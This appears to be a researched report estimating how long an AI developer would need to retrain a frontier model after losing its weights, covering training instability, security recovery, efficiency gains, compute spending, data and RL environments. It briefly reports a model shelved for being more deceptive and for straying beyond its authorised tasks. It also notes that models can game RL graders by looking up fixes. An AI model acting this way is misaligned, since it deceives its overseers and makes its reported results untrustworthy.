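A run can also keep going while the model gets worse. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but some do lasting damage, and engineers then restart training from an earlier checkpoint.

The 375-billion-weight K2-Horizon model had 376 spikes in 450,000 steps of pre-training, by its team's definition. The team rolled the run back 40 times, and more than half of the spikes occurred in steps it later discarded. The deepest rollback undid 4,217 steps, about 1 percent of the run. Four smaller models in the same family trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, with settings scaled to their size. The 3.7-billion-weight model needed 1 rollback, the 7-billion-weight model needed 43, and the other two needed 5 and 13, so size doesn't explain the difference. Some of it was presumably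 luck, so repeating a run that needed few rollbacks could take many.

Other teams had fewer problems. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one spike in all of pre-training. Arcee, an American developer, published a training curve with no spikes for a model of 400 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens. But that curve covers only the successful attempt, and Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) mention in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that their first attempts were unstable. They stabilised the model partly by changing how it shares out work among its experts, the sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens.

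A developer repeating a run would already know the fixes found during the first one. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3, but its much larger successor, V4, was harder to train. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rollbacks helped only temporarily because the loss spikes kept returning. The team eventually found two remedies. It stopped updating the router, which chooses the experts for each token, in sync with the rest of the model, and it capped certain intermediate values. If DeepSeek lost V4's weights but kept its code, it could use both remedies from the first step of a new run.

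A repeat run would also benefit from software improvements made during the original. ByteDance's engineers began both of their runs with a basic version of the code and kept tuning it, until the chips were working 1.25 times as efficiently in the longer run and 1.58 times in the shorter one. If these gains came steadily, a repeat that started with the final code would take about 10 percent less time than the longer run and 18 percent less than the shorter one. It would also have fewer interruptions, since 45 of the 125 incidents in the shorter run came from engineers changing the code or data, or undoing changes that had caused trouble.

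But most of this knowledge is specific to a cluster. When the Solar Open team expanded from 16 servers to 60, its training speed fell by 22 percent until engineers rearranged how the servers shared the work. A storage bottleneck also appeared that tests on two to four servers had not revealed. Arcee trained on brand-new Nvidia B300 chips and had recurring chip faults, which new firmware gradually reduced. A developer that reruns its recipe on the original machines avoids these problems, but one that moves to a much larger cluster to save time, or to a different kind of chip, may have to solve new ones.

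### Models that finish and disappoint

Developers rarely write technical reports about failed training runs, so nearly all published logs come from runs that produced a usable model. Most of the evidence about failed runs comes from journalists quoting unnamed employees.

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion weights, in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but was holding it back because of poor results in internal tests. The delay happened because the model performed too poorly to justify its cost, not because Meta lost the weights or had to stop the run.

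The successor to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model also fell behind schedule in 2025. The Information reported in June that the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train it on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a successful run despite help from Huawei's engineers, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. If that account is right, a skilled developer with a strong record can lose months by changing its hardware.

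A capable model can also fail its developer's safety tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI had released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A developer that had lost all its weights would have no replacement nearly ready and would have to repair or retrain the failed model.

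Repeating a proven recipe greatly reduces the risk of a disappointing model. Meta didn't know whether Behemoth's recipe would work at that size, whereas a developer that had already tested and released a model would know that its recipe had worked at least once. The published logs describe recipes that succeeded, but that bias matters less here than in a forecast for a new model, because the developer would also be repeating a successful recipe.

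This reassurance applies only to models that the developer had finished. If the best model lost was halfway through training, nobody knows whether it would have turned out well. The developer might first rebuild its last finished model, which is safer, or risk training the unfinished one again from the start. Hardware faults also occur about as often when a developer repeats a recipe as when it tries a new one.

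### Why the rebuilt model has to be tested again

Even with the same code and data, a second run normally produces different weights, because training starts from random numbers and the software shuffles the data randomly. Engineers can reproduce the random numbers by recording the seed, the number from which the software generates them.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A training run adds up results from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on timing and on how engineers have divided the work. Each difference is tiny, but it affects every later step.

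Engineers can repeat a training run exactly under controlled conditions. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes small single-chip runs that gave identical numbers when repeated with the same seed on the same model of chip. After improving its code, ByteDance sometimes rewinds a production run by a few steps and checks that the errors match the earlier ones exactly. To recreate a whole frontier model this way, a developer would need the same kind of chips in the same arrangement and would have to repeat every rollback and mid-run change at the same step. It would also have to give up some of the fastest routines, as Meta does when it uses exact repeats to look for faulty servers. A developer has little reason to do all this if an equally capable model would be enough.

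Overall capability seems fairly repeatable across training runs. Salpekar and colleagues trained models with three billion active weights while repeatedly removing groups of chips, which changed how much data went into many of the steps. The errors fluctuated for a while, but the final models were about as good as those from undisturbed runs. Pythia, a family of small research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, provides a larger set of comparisons. According to *Pythia* (2023), the team had to train the whole set a second time, which doubled the total to about 544,000 chip-hours. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 more versions, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Most learned in much the same way, with a few outliers.

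Particular behaviours can vary far more between training runs than average scores do. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) gave 100 copies of one small language model the same further training, changing only the random choices. The copies all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent when tested on whether they could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". This shows that similar overall scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike, though the spread may be narrower in frontier models, because these models were tiny by current standards and the researchers varied only the last stage of training.

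The developer therefore has to test the rebuilt model for safety again, but it can reuse the old tests, the lists of known weaknesses and the fixes that worked last time. This should save a good deal of time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. Much of that work went into finding out what such a model would do and how to control it, and a second attempt would start with most of those answers. The developer could also use the rebuilt model for its own research before it was ready for customers, although an untested model could do damage inside the company too.

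### Making attacked systems trustworthy

If an attack destroyed the weights, the developer can't safely start the new run until it has removed the attackers from its systems. No AI developer has published an account of recovering from such an attack, but the shipping company Maersk had to recover from a comparable one in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware wiped most of its computers. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Andy Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, adds that some employees worked for nearly two months to rebuild the company's software.

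The recovery also depended on luck. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that track who may use the network. Maersk couldn't restore the network without their data, and every controller had lost it except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

An AI developer would have some advantages over Maersk. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, has about 12,500 servers. That is about three times as many as Maersk rebuilt, but they are nearly identical, so engineers can reinstall their software automatically and in parallel. The developer could also clean the training cluster first and leave payroll, email and office computers for later.

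An AI developer would need its systems to work, as Maersk did, but would also need to know that nobody had subtly altered its code, data or hardware. Accidental faults show how slow this kind of search can be. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions on Meta's cluster to seven servers that were making silent calculation errors, and the investigations took several hours to several days. Meta now looks for such servers by running the same small training job on many machines and comparing the results, which a developer could also do after an attack. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of the chips with this problem.

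Ten days, the time Maersk took, is a reasonable first guess for getting a training cluster back into service, though several weeks is more likely if the developer suspects hidden tampering. Engineers can clean the systems for post-training and serving customers while pre-training runs. The largest clusters can perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days, so a developer that owned one might spend longer making it safe to use than repeating a pre-training run of that size.

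## Measuring how fast an equally capable model gets cheaper

A developer that has lost its weights can usually train an equally capable model with less computation than the original run used, because training methods and data keep improving. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and they measure it by tracking the least computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability over the years.

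Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, using the performance of AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, as the fixed level. They concluded that, in areas with heavy investment, better methods were having about as large an effect as Moore's Law had had on chips.

The best-known older estimate for language models is that, from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a research summary, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The estimate covers only pre-training and measures performance by how well models predict text.

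### The newer estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, judged models by their test results instead, so their estimate also reflects improvements in post-training. A single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. They therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, using the models that had taken several of the same tests to link the easy ones to the hard ones. They then assumed that

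capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computation when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where models in the same generation share a recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

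The result is very sensitive to k. The saving is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. The full range is from no saving to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best recipes rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Estimates are higher still for matching a capability level that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked at the model that reached each of several scores with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and about 60-fold by another. A critic on LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests.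 Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the critic expected the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

The catch-up figures seem relevant to a developer rebuilding its own model, because it is also returning to a level it has already reached. But some catch-up comes from distillation, and a developer whose best model led the field has no better model to learn from. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure for such a developer, though anything from threefold to tenfold would be unsurprising.

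### Whether the gains depend on scale

Some improvements help large models far more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important inventions from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of more than 200, much of which they attribute to methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One example is the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

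Other experiments on small models also find slow progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates gains of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design makes larger runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show.

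Progress has been much faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to a summary of *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a six- to sevenfold speedup per year. This comes closest to what a rebuilding developer cares about, because it measures elapsed time on fixed hardware. But the contestants were all optimising for one small target, and their techniques may not work on a model a thousand times larger.

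A frontier developer trains at the scale where these methods help most, so the small-scale figures probably understate its savings. The companies' own figures may overstate them slightly. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how companies arrive at the rumoured gains of tenfold a year and illustrates the method with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and calculates that last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about threefold. If the company instead used the new methods at last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, last year's methods might need only 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. A developer trying to regain last year's performance should expect a gain nearer the lower figure.

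### What the 2026 loss records add

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress on this measure is key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the record for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

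This doesn't show that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, and OpenAI may have done that too. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because OpenAI applied earlier research late.

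Loss also doesn't capture the effect of post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but scored little better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Indices of overall capability don't show the same break in early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

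The record is still useful because it shows how uneven progress can be. Even if progress averages sixfold a year, a developer may make none in a particular three months. Pre-training at OpenAI hardly improved for years, and then changed a great deal within a single year.

### How much computation a newer recipe saves

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a recipe that is m months newer needs g^(−m/12) of the original computation.

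| Yearly gain | One month newer | Three months newer | Six months newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3-fold | 91% | 76% | 58% |
| 6-fold | 86% | 64% | 41% |
| 16-fold | 79% | 50% | 25% |

The developer already has much of this saving on the day of the loss. If it fixed the lost model's training recipe six months earlier, it can immediately use six months of newer methods. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a run that originally took 10^26 FLOP would now need about 4.1×10^25. That cuts the computing time from 29 days to 12 on 100,000 H100s. On 200,000 newer chips, the time falls from about 6 days to between 2 and 3, which hardly matters.

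Hardware improves more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, so the cost of each operation falls by about 26 percent a year, or 7 percent in three months. With efficiency also improving sixfold a year, an equally capable model trained three months later would cost about 59 percent as much. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of retraining but doesn't make the surviving chips any faster.

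To save time, the developer needs more chips or faster ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site growing at that rate would have about 1.35 times the capacity after three months. But sites grow when a building opens or a shipment arrives, so a developer's capacity might not increase at all in those three months, or it might increase by much more.

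### Whether to start now or wait

Suppose the developer could start today or wait for better methods. If the run would take T years now and the developer waits w years, the total time is

w + T × g^(−w)

Waiting before retraining shortens the total time only if T, the length in years of a run started now, is greater than 1/ln(g), where g is the factor by which training time falls with each year of waiting. If g is six, that threshold is 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. For a 29-day run, waiting a month would save only about four days of training, so starting at once is faster. A run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take 434 days if started now. In theory, the fastest plan is to wait 154 days and then train for 204, finishing 76 days sooner. In practice, a developer facing a run that long would look for more chips first.

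Epoch AI's argument against very long training runs applies the same trade-off to a developer with a fixed release date. Assuming yearly gains of threefold from better methods and 1.35-fold from better hardware, Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the yearly gain from methods is sixfold, the estimate falls to 5.7 months.

Developers don't seem to plan this way, however. In 95 past runs, the chips were on average about two and a half years behind the best available. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks often brings no better hardware. Developers can also reuse their chips after a run. Researchers associated with EleutherAI have said that progress is too hard to predict for them to time runs around it. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which is consistent with the limit but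 also with many other explanations.

This criticism has little effect on whether a developer should retrain promptly or wait after a loss. Most of the repeat runs calculated earlier take well under five months, so starting promptly is better under any of the central estimates. The developer will spend days or weeks making its systems trustworthy anyway, and it can use that time to decide which newer methods are safe to include.

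### Training the next model instead

The developer was probably already preparing a successor when it lost its weights. gw estimates that only five or six months separated Spud, OpenAI's March 2026 model, from GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a developer would soon have replaced the lost model anyway, and may prefer to train the next one instead of retraining the old one.

Suppose the lost model took 10^26 FLOP, the next one will take 3×10^26, and each needs 42 days of reinforcement learning and 30 days of testing. On 200,000 newer chips, repeating the lost model takes 78 days and training the next one takes 89. The developer would probably choose the next model, because waiting 11 more days gets it a better model and avoids doing the 72 days of reinforcement learning and testing twice. On 100,000 H100s, repeating the lost model takes 101 days and training the next one takes 159, and a company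 with no product to sell might not want to wait the extra two months.

The project could also take a checkpoint from partway through the larger run and post-train it on other chips as a stopgap. With the newer methods, that checkpoint might already be about as good as the lost base model.

Developers have previously changed their training methods instead of repeating or scaling up the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods developers adopted from late 2024 let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI used these methods to make GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably took less computation to train.

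A new recipe is riskier than a proven one, though, as DeepSeek found with V4 and Meta found with Behemoth. The next model may also rely on training data that the lost models were supposed to generate. A developer that had nearly finished testing its new recipe would have good reason to use it, but one that had barely started might do better to repeat the old recipe with a few proven improvements.

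### What better methods don't shorten

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that combining better methods and more chips into one measure of "effective compute" hides the difference between work that can be split among chips and work that must be done in sequence. That difference is large for a developer rebuilding its model. Suppose the developer needs 10 days to clean its systems, 29 for pre-training on 100,000 H100s, 42 for reinforcement learning and 30 for testing, a total of 111 days. Cutting the pre-training computation to 41 percent of the original amount shortens the total by 15 percent, to 94 days. On the faster cluster, the total falls only from 88 days to about 84.

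Better methods can also shorten reinforcement learning. If they allow a smaller model to match the lost one, the smaller model will write its attempts faster. But the table shows only savings in computation, and no published estimate gives how much the number of sequential steps or the length of safety testing changes each year.

Gains after the loss are also less certain than those before it, because someone still has to discover them. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as depending on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) similarly models it as depending on investment in computing power. A developer will therefore slow its own research if it moves its experimental chips to the rerun, and losing its AI research assistants will also slow it.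 If research runs at half its usual pace for three months, a recipe from the end of that period will need 80 percent of the original computation instead of 64 percent. Methods published by other companies would offset some of the slowdown, though rivals could use them too.

A developer keeps the gains it made before the loss only if it still has what produced them. In Patel and Han's small models, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer that lost its filtered and generated datasets along with its weights might therefore need more computation to retrain than it used the first time, until it had recreated those datasets.

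## What company accounts show about the work that precedes the final run

Developers find better methods mostly by experiment, and the experiments use far more computing power than the final runs that produce finished models. A developer that loses its weights doesn't have to repeat the experiments if it still has the results. Company accounts show roughly how much computing power this would save.

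### How much research computing goes to final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of that spending at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They define a final run as all the computation used to train one released model, including its post-training. They count everything else as research, including running experiments of all sizes, generating synthetic data, and training models that the company never released.

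| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | The same share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | 35 days |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | 82 days |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | 45 days |

The last column converts money into time by assuming that a company pays about the same for every chip-hour, so a tenth of its spending buys a tenth of its chip time. On that assumption, OpenAI's whole 2024 research fleet could have repeated that year's final runs in about 35 days if engineers could have divided the work freely among the chips. They can't do that with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI would need to retrain only its best model, and its fleet has probably grown since.

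The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to runs that produced released models, such as GPT-4.5. That estimate relies on media reporting, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Denain and Wu had better evidence for the two Chinese companies, which sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu used the formula for training time to convert the size of each final run into chip-hours, then multiplied by a price per chip-hour.

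Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Because companies pay for computing months before they release a model, Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later.

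MiniMax's figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers computing it bought from others but not its own machines. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and the lower range would make final runs more expensive.

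If a developer's best model was unreleased, these figures would count that model's training as research rather than as a final run. The final-run share would therefore understate what the developer has to repeat to rebuild it.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

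That split doesn't separate final runs from experiments, but the run sizes given earlier allow a rough check. At $1.95 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $135 million. If research accounted for more than half of the bill, it cost at least $4.5 billion, and one run of that size was at most 3 percent of research spending. A run of 3×10^26 FLOP, the outside guess for Claude Fable 5.0, would be about 9 percent. Lower utilization in reinforcement learning would raise both figures, and Anthropic trains several models a year, so its final runs together would take a larger share. Even so, these figures are roughly consistent with the small shares that Denain and Wu found.

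Outsiders should also be careful about using the filing to convert money into time. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, so each of those dollars bought less computing. Anthropic is also moving from buying cloud services, which it records as an expense when the capacity becomes available, to leasing equipment, which accountants treat more like an investment. The same chips could therefore appear in the accounts at different times, depending on the contract. The filing doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much is in use.

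Companies also sort their costs differently. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. That training figure probably includes experiments, so it isn't a fair comparison with OpenAI's $500 million. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, but this doesn't show what the computers were used for.

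The OpenAI split also dates from 2024, before reinforcement learning took up much of a typical training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The share for final runs could have risen or fallen a lot since 2024.

### What the experiments bought

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs in 2024. Some of that money paid for things that would not survive a loss of weights. It paid for unreleased models, which would be lost along with the released ones, and for idle chips. Research chips sit idle more than chips in a final run because engineers have to debug failed jobs and set up the next experiment. No company has published how much it spent on each.

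Much of the rest went toward learning what works, and that knowledge is easy to keep. An experiment that occupied thousands of chips for a week may produce a few graphs and a decision to use one setting instead of another. If the developer recorded the result, it never has to run that experiment again. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, research took about nine times as much computing as the final runs, or 330 days of the fleet's time compared with 35. A developer that lost all its records might have to repeat a good part of those 330 days, but not all of them, because its staff would remember many of the results.

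Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could, in principle, match the results at a fraction of the original cost. A developer that still had its own records would be better placed than any competitor, because it would know the exact settings and what had failed as well as what had worked. Relying on what other companies have published would save much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying the leaders hasn't spared them that cost.

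The records are experiment logs, which contain settings, error curves, test scores and engineers' notes. No developer has published the size of its collection, but numbers and text take up little space compared with weights. Nobody sells these logs. Developers may keep them on a separate tracking service or in internal documents, where they could survive the loss of a training cluster's storage, but engineers may leave the most detailed logs on the cluster.

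### Training data

Cleaned pre-training data take up more space than weights. At four bytes per token, the Olmo 3 pool of 9 trillion tokens would occupy about 36 terabytes. That fits on a couple of large hard disks, so keeping a spare copy elsewhere costs almost nothing. But the training machines need to read the working copy quickly, so it is often kept on the same storage that receives the checkpoints, which makes it among the materials most likely to be lost along with the weights.

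Leading developers don't publish how long their datasets took to build. If the filtering code survives, engineers can rerun it on newly collected raw data. However, some web pages will have disappeared, and some of the filters are small models that the developer would first have to retrain or replace. The developer can't buy the finished data mixture, but it could save time by starting with a public one, such as Olmo 3's, and accepting a somewhat worse model or a longer training run.

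Human preference data record which of two answers people liked better, and expert data include solutions that specialists wrote by hand. Developers buy much of this from outside companies. Surge, one of the largest, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, another supplier, above $1.4 billion. These totals cover all the suppliers' customers, so a single year of data collection cost any one developer less.

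A million comparisons of ten kilobytes each take up ten gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A supplier may still have a copy if its contract allowed it to keep one. If no copy survives, the developer has to pay people to make the comparisons again, perhaps through a different supplier. Scale once worked for all the leading developers, but Meta has since absorbed most of it. The material also includes answers that earlier models wrote, and their usefulness depends on how well a new model can learn from them.

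### The market for RL environments

An RL environment might be a copy of a software project in which the model must fix a bug so that the project's tests pass. Another might be an imitation of Airbnb's website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city. The grader, which scores the attempts, is usually a program but is sometimes another model that judges them against a list of criteria.

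For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments and companies that train models on them. Interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as those the supplier can also sell to other developers.

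Figures for Anthropic's total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expects that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even that growth would probably leave it well short of $1 billion. But the estimate leaves out other subjects, and Anthropic may not spend as much as it discussed.

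Whether a developer can buy its environments again depends mainly on who built them. A supplier that sold an environment to several customers still has it and could deliver another copy within days. If the environment was exclusive, the contract determines whether the supplier kept a copy. Environments that the developer built itself are the hardest to replace. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that developers were doing more of this work in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies that helped build environments around their own products could presumably help again.

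Replacing a large collection of tasks takes time because quality control is difficult. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Models can get a high score without doing the task, such as by looking up the fix in a later version of the project, and builders need many rounds of revision to prevent this. AI coding tools can copy a website quickly, but a researcher at one developer complained that many of the results were too buggy to be useful.

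Some of this checking needs a capable model, which the developer no longer has. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because the training algorithm relies on the difference between good and bad attempts. Developers therefore want the model to succeed at least occasionally, for example once in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may drop a task when the success rate reaches about 70 percent. After the loss, the developer would have to judge difficulty with another company's model or wait for its new base model. If it still had the old environments, it would also have the old success rates as a guide.

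Environments are mostly code, so a copy may survive in the developer's code archive. But thousands of them run next to the model during training, and their large files, such as databases and copies of websites, could well be on the same systems as the weights. Even if an environment's code and files survive, its grader will be gone if it was one of the developer's own models. Engineers will then need to find a substitute and check that it gives similar scores.

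### Code and tests

A training program of tens of thousands of lines takes up a few megabytes, and programmers normally have copies of the code they are working on. The code is therefore among the materials least likely to disappear completely, unless the company's security rules keep all of it on central machines. It is also hard to replace, because the working training code that open projects publish is not tuned for a leading developer's own models and clusters.

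The code for running models would matter too, even if the developer had no customers, because reinforcement learning uses it to generate attempts at tasks. Anthropic has software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and wrote in its S-1 that this software took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If this software were lost, engineers could still pre-train a model on a single cluster with one kind of chip while they rebuilt it, but they would struggle to use the rest of the developer's chips for reinforcement learning.

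Test suites are the questions and tasks developers use to measure a model's abilities and look for dangerous behaviour. Many are public, and anyone can download them again. Private ones are usually small enough to copy easily, and developers have a reason to store them apart from the training data, since a model trained on its test questions gets misleadingly high scores. The companies that sell RL environments also build tests, though one supplier's employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were 10 to 20 times as common. No developer has published the cost of its private tests. If those tests were lost, staff could write new ones while the model trained.

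### Two cases

If only the weights are lost, the developer needs 88 days under the earlier assumptions: 10 to clean its systems, 6 for pre-training on 200,000 newer chips, 42 for reinforcement learning and 30 for testing. Reinforcement learning and testing account for 72 of those days. The surviving materials add no delay, provided that engineers can replace any missing graders in the first 16 days, before reinforcement learning begins.

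In the other case, the developer has also lost its RL environments and cleaned data but still has its code. Assume collecting and filtering the data again takes 30 days once the systems are clean. For the environments, assume the developer needs 50,000 tasks, each of which takes an expert 10 hours to write and check. At $100 an hour, each task would cost $1,000, well within the price range that Barber and Denain found. A thousand experts working 40 hours a week would need 12.5 weeks, or about 90 days with a little time to get started. All these inputs are invented because no developer has published its own figures.

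The total then depends on whether reinforcement learning has to wait for the whole collection or can begin with the tasks that are ready.

| Lost along with the weights | Training waits for all the tasks | Training starts with the tasks that are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 88 days | 88 days |
| Cleaned data | 118 days | 118 days |
| RL environments | 162 days | 120 days |
| Both | 162 days | 120 days |

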